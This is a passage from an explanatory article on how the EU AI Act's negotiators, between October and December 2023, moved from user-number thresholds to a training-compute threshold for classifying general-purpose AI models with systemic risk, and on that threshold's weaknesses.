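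This understanding lasted about two weeks. At a technical meeting on Friday 10 November, Parliament's representatives walked out after learning that large member states now opposed any binding rules for foundation models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives this date, while Kohn and van Neerven give 9 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to even odds.

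France and Germany led the opposition, supported by Italy, and were concerned about their own AI companies. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of being founded, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had recently received a large funding commitment. Both companies feared that the rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Corporate Europe Observatory emphasises personal connections, citing Cédric O, a former French digital minister and by then an adviser to Mistral, who wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect ban European language models.

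Italy, France and Germany set out their position on 18 November 2023 in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They rejected "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach for foundation models. They proposed instead that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards", short documents describing a model's capabilities, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. The EU would consider sanctions only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the breaches.

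France, Germany and Italy called the approach in their paper "mandatory self-regulation", though only the model cards were mandatory and developers would initially face no penalty for omitting them. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

The negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress on the issue. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament would accept a code of conduct only alongside some basic obligations, and that it wanted binding rules for models that posed systemic risks. The presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes. Amnesty International urged the three governments to stop delaying the Act. When the member states' ambassadors discussed the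 matter on 1 December, France still opposed tough regulation, while other countries were somewhat more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

This dispute was about models, while the tier for systems at scale would have regulated products. In their joint paper, Italy, France and Germany asked the negotiators to distinguish between models and general-purpose AI systems, and wrote that regulating the systems "seems more in line with the risk-based approach". They argued that the risks lie in how AI systems are applied and not in the technology itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* also reported that the three countries wanted the law to focus on general-purpose systems and their uses. Their opposition alone therefore does not explain why the tier for systems at scale disappeared.

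They may still have disliked the tier. They wanted to reduce administrative burdens, and by regulating systems they probably meant setting rules for particular uses, as in the Council's 2022 position. The tier would have covered a chatbot because of its number of users, whatever they used it for. But the joint paper does not mention user numbers, and the presidency may have abandoned the tier before the talks broke down. In Kohn and van Neerven's summary of the presidency's 5 November draft, the duties for GPAI systems depend on whether customers use them for high-risk purposes, and the summary does not mention user numbers.

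## Why the final Act relies on training compute

After the October trilogue, the negotiators argued mostly about how to identify the most powerful models. The presidency's draft of 5 November would have required providers to register these models in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits, but it contained no definition of them. The Parliament wanted the definition in the Act, while the Council, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), would have given the Commission 18 months after the Act's entry into force to supply one.

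Leading members of the Parliament proposed criteria in early November. DLA Piper (2023), another law firm, lists the size of the training data, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), computing resources and performance on benchmarks, "among others". These four criteria describe the model rather than its users. The Commission would then work out how to measure the criteria and adjust the thresholds as technology changed.

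On 19 November, after the talks had broken down, the Commission circulated a compromise. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission proposed to identify these models at first by computing power. The negotiators discussed the compromise two days later, and it became the new basis for the talks.

The full draft that the presidency sent the ambassadors on 28 November contained neither the tier for widely used systems nor the figure of 45 million. It is unclear at which step the tier was dropped, though the law firms' summaries of the earlier November texts do not mention a user tier either. None of these documents gives a reason for the change.

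### 28 November: a user threshold for models

One of the two user thresholds survived in the draft of 28 November, though in a different place. Under Article A of the Council of the EU text, a general-purpose model would carry systemic risk in any of three cases:

- it had high-impact capabilities, which the draft presumed if its training took more than 10^26 FLOPs;
- it had a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the draft presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it;
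- the AI Office decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

In October, the figure of 10,000 had applied to systems. Applying it to models instead made little difference to a company that sells access to its model through an API, because the same developers register either way. The change mattered more to a company that built a popular assistant on someone else's model, because that company would no longer have had any duties based on its number of users.

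The new draft's annex of criteria for the AI Office's decisions listed the model's parameters or training data, the cost of training and performance benchmarks. The draft did not refer to end users. For general-purpose systems, the presidency kept only rules about high-risk uses.

At first, most models subject to the stricter duties would probably have met the business-user threshold rather than the compute threshold. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOPs, a fifth of the compute threshold. But OpenAI very probably had more than 10,000 business customers in the EU, so GPT-4 would have faced the stricter duties under the business-user threshold.

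However, the threshold did not fit well with the draft's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A popular model of average ability would have been classified as carrying systemic risk, even though by that definition it could not pose any.

### The December deal

A new version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), followed on 6 December, the first day of the final trilogue. It lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs and removed reach from the automatic triggers. It moved the threshold of 10,000 business users to the annex of criteria for individual decisions. The number of registered end users reappeared as the last criterion in that annex, without a numerical threshold.

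The drafters evidently worked in a hurry. The item on business users has a stray number and an unclosed bracket, and the text still refers to a reach criterion that it no longer contains.

The negotiators still regarded reach as a source of risk. They added it to the definition of systemic risk and stated in a new recital that such risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach". But a large number of users would no longer automatically place a model in the upper tier.

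Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing Euractiv, reported a provisional agreement along these lines on 7 December. The negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOPs, according to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The lowest would have included models much weaker than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Experts told Fortune (2023) that only GPT-4 qualified automatically at 10^25 FLOPs.

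*Classification of general purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, which became Article 51 of the final Act. A model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

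The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when making these decisions. The first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the amount of training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The fifth covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach and its number of registered end users.

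A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. This presumption covers only one of the criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether the model is equivalent to models with high-impact capabilities. The annex sets no threshold for end users, so having products with 45 million users does not by itself give a model special status under the AI Act.

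### Two invented models under three texts

Two hypothetical models, both offered by companies that sell access through an API, show how much the trigger changed. One took 5×10^24 FLOPs to train and has 12,000 registered business users in the EU. The other took 3×10^25 FLOPs and has only a few customers.

| | Popular model: 5×10^24 FLOPs, 12,000 business users | Large model: 3×10^25 FLOPs, few users |
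|---|---|---|
| October paper | At-scale duties for the system sold through the API | No at-scale duties; unclear whether it is "very capable" |
| Draft of 28 November | Systemic risk presumed from reach | No automatic classification |
| Final Act | No automatic classification; the Commission may designate it | Systemic risk presumed from compute |

The October paper would have required the popular model's provider to have outside red-teaming and a risk management system, unless it obtained an exemption. The large model's status would have depended on a threshold for which the paper gave no number. The Council of the European Union (2023) wanted to set that threshold at the level of the most capable models expected in 2024 or 2025, so a model only slightly larger than GPT-4, which dated from March 2023, might well have fallen below it.

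The draft of 28 November and the final Act treat the two models in opposite ways, though the version of 6 December came only eight days after that draft. Under the November draft, the popular model's provider would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, and the large model would have avoided the stricter duties unless the AI Office intervened. Under the final Act, the large model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

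The large model's provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". A lack of customers would probably be a weak argument, since it is poor evidence of the model's own characteristics and could change within weeks.

The popular model is a harder case because the Commission's power to act on reach alone is uncertain. The Commission could point to the model's 12,000 business users, but if the model is well behind the leading ones, the decision would have to rest on impact rather than capabilities, and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Kutterer asks whether this definition excludes known risks of smaller models even when those risks become systemic, and notes that most of the risks OpenAI described for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller predecessors.

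### Reasons for choosing compute

The clearest official reason is in the presidency's October paper, which explained that researchers used training compute as a proxy because they lacked tools to predict and measure the capabilities of the most advanced models. The presidency acknowledged that the proxy came from very recent research that covered only large language models. It expected later rules to set out better methods and the Commission to update the threshold accordingly.

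Compute works as a proxy because language models generally improve when developers make them larger and train them on more data, and both require more computation. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.02×10^25 FLOPs, just above the Act's threshold.

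Kutterer describes another rough method, which multiplies the speed of the computers by the time they spend on training. If 10,000 chips each perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^25 FLOPs after about 29 days.

A developer knows these figures before training begins, but not how many customers will register. This early knowledge is the second official reason for relying on compute. The draft of 28 November required notification within two weeks after a model met a threshold. The version of 6 December added the case where "it becomes known that these requirements will be met". According to a recital of the final Act, developers must plan and reserve computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

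This matters most for risks that could arise soon after release. The recital of 6 December mentions help with developing weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. If a model can help someone build a weapon, a regulator would want the tests finished before the model has 10,000 customers.

Other explanations are inferences. One is that compute suited a law that had come to focus on models, because compute is a property of the model. This argument does not appear in the November drafts, but it fits the order of events, since the negotiators dropped the tier for systems before they settled on a compute figure.

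Politics may also explain the use of compute. Taylor Wessing observed that tiers based on a model's power would mainly affect the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Only GPT-4 exceeded the compute threshold, so the threshold did not immediately affect Mistral or Aleph Alpha, the companies whose interests France and Germany were defending. Either company might have passed 10,000 business users through commercial success alone, so the compute threshold may have made the December version easier for the two governments to accept.

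The United States may also have influenced the choice of training compute. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the presidency's draft used the same figure four weeks later. The order was part of the European debate. In *Miles Apart* (2023), dated 21 November, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared the proposals and argued that the French, German and Italian plan fell below even the minimal standard set by the order.

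The presidency proposed a compute threshold on 17 October, before Biden signed his executive order, so the order cannot have been the source of the idea. It may have influenced the choice of 10^26, but Kutterer points to a July 2023 research paper that had already suggested this number as a simple test for potentially dangerous models. The EU and the US may both have taken it from that research. In any case, the EU abandoned the figure in the December version.

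### What a compute threshold misses

Industry groups had objected in 2023 that a compute threshold becomes outdated. Kutterer likewise expected it to "decay over time", because smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOPs in 2023 could be matched in 2026 by one that needed only 1.25×10^24, and the provider of the newer model would not have to notify anyone.

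Companies keep building larger computing clusters, so more models pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models, whereas experts had named only one in December 2023.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block, but no single number would solve the problems created by both trends. Raising the threshold would again limit the tier to the largest models but miss more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would capture efficient models along with many unremarkable ones.

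Distillation is a related difficulty, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and give it some of the large model's abilities with much less compute. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly address this by counting the computation a developer spends on generating synthetic training data toward the model's total. But producing the answers usually takes far less computation than training the large model did, so the small model's total can still be below 10^25 FLOPs.

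A third weakness is that the threshold excludes computation used after training. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when given more computation at that stage. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they achieve, depending on how much computation their providers allow for each answer.

The Commission can deal with all three cases by designating individual models, provided it finds out about them. To designate a model, it needs evidence about the model's capabilities, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Regulators will need the threshold less as they get better at testing models.

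#### Reach as the missing factor

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show how many people the model affects. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act shares many criteria with the centre's December 2023 proposal but makes compute, rather than demonstrated market impact, the default criterion.

Stanford CRFM also criticises the lack of access to models for outside researchers, who do have access to the largest online services under the DSA. Without third-party audits and reports of adverse events, regulators will find it harder to collect evidence of the harm that models actually cause. They would need such evidence to replace compute with a measure of impact.

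A study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023 offers a way to combine the two factors. As Kutterer explains, the study assessed systemic risk under the DSA from both the severity of the content and the size of its audience. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needs to pose a systemic risk. By this reasoning, compute is a rough guide to severity and user numbers are a guide to audience, so a law that relies on only one of them will misjudge some cases. Kutterer cautions that the method does not transfer directly, because a model's answers are not public in the way that platform posts are.

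The AI Act leaves some risk management to the DSA. The drafts of 28 November and 6 December and the final Act all include a recital about models built into very large online platforms or search engines. Under this recital, a provider that manages risks as the DSA requires is presumed to fulfil the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The recital became more important when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

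This arrangement has gaps. Kutterer objects that the recital seems to be written as if the platform developed the model itself, when the platform may have bought access from another company. A popular assistant that is neither a platform nor a search engine and runs on a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs also falls outside both sets of special duties, unless the Commission designates the model.

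### How the Commission interprets the rules

In its published answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission explains that the AI Office monitors technological and industrial developments, and that the Commission may change the threshold or add others so that the rules continue to single out the most advanced models. It estimates that training a model at the current threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Few small companies can spend that much, so most of them avoid the stricter duties.

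The July 2025 guidelines also use compute to help identify which models are general-purpose. A model usually counts as one if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs and can generate text, speech, images or video. Models therefore usually enter the ordinary tier at about one hundredth of the compute that brings them into the upper tier.

In its answers, the Commission lists the number of users as one ground for designating further models, alongside evaluations of capabilities, scalability and access to tools. It has paid particular attention to tools because of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. On its AI Act Service Desk, the Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation, though it describes its views on agents as preliminary. If a small model powered agents in thousands of companies, the Commission could consider both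 its autonomy and its number of business users.
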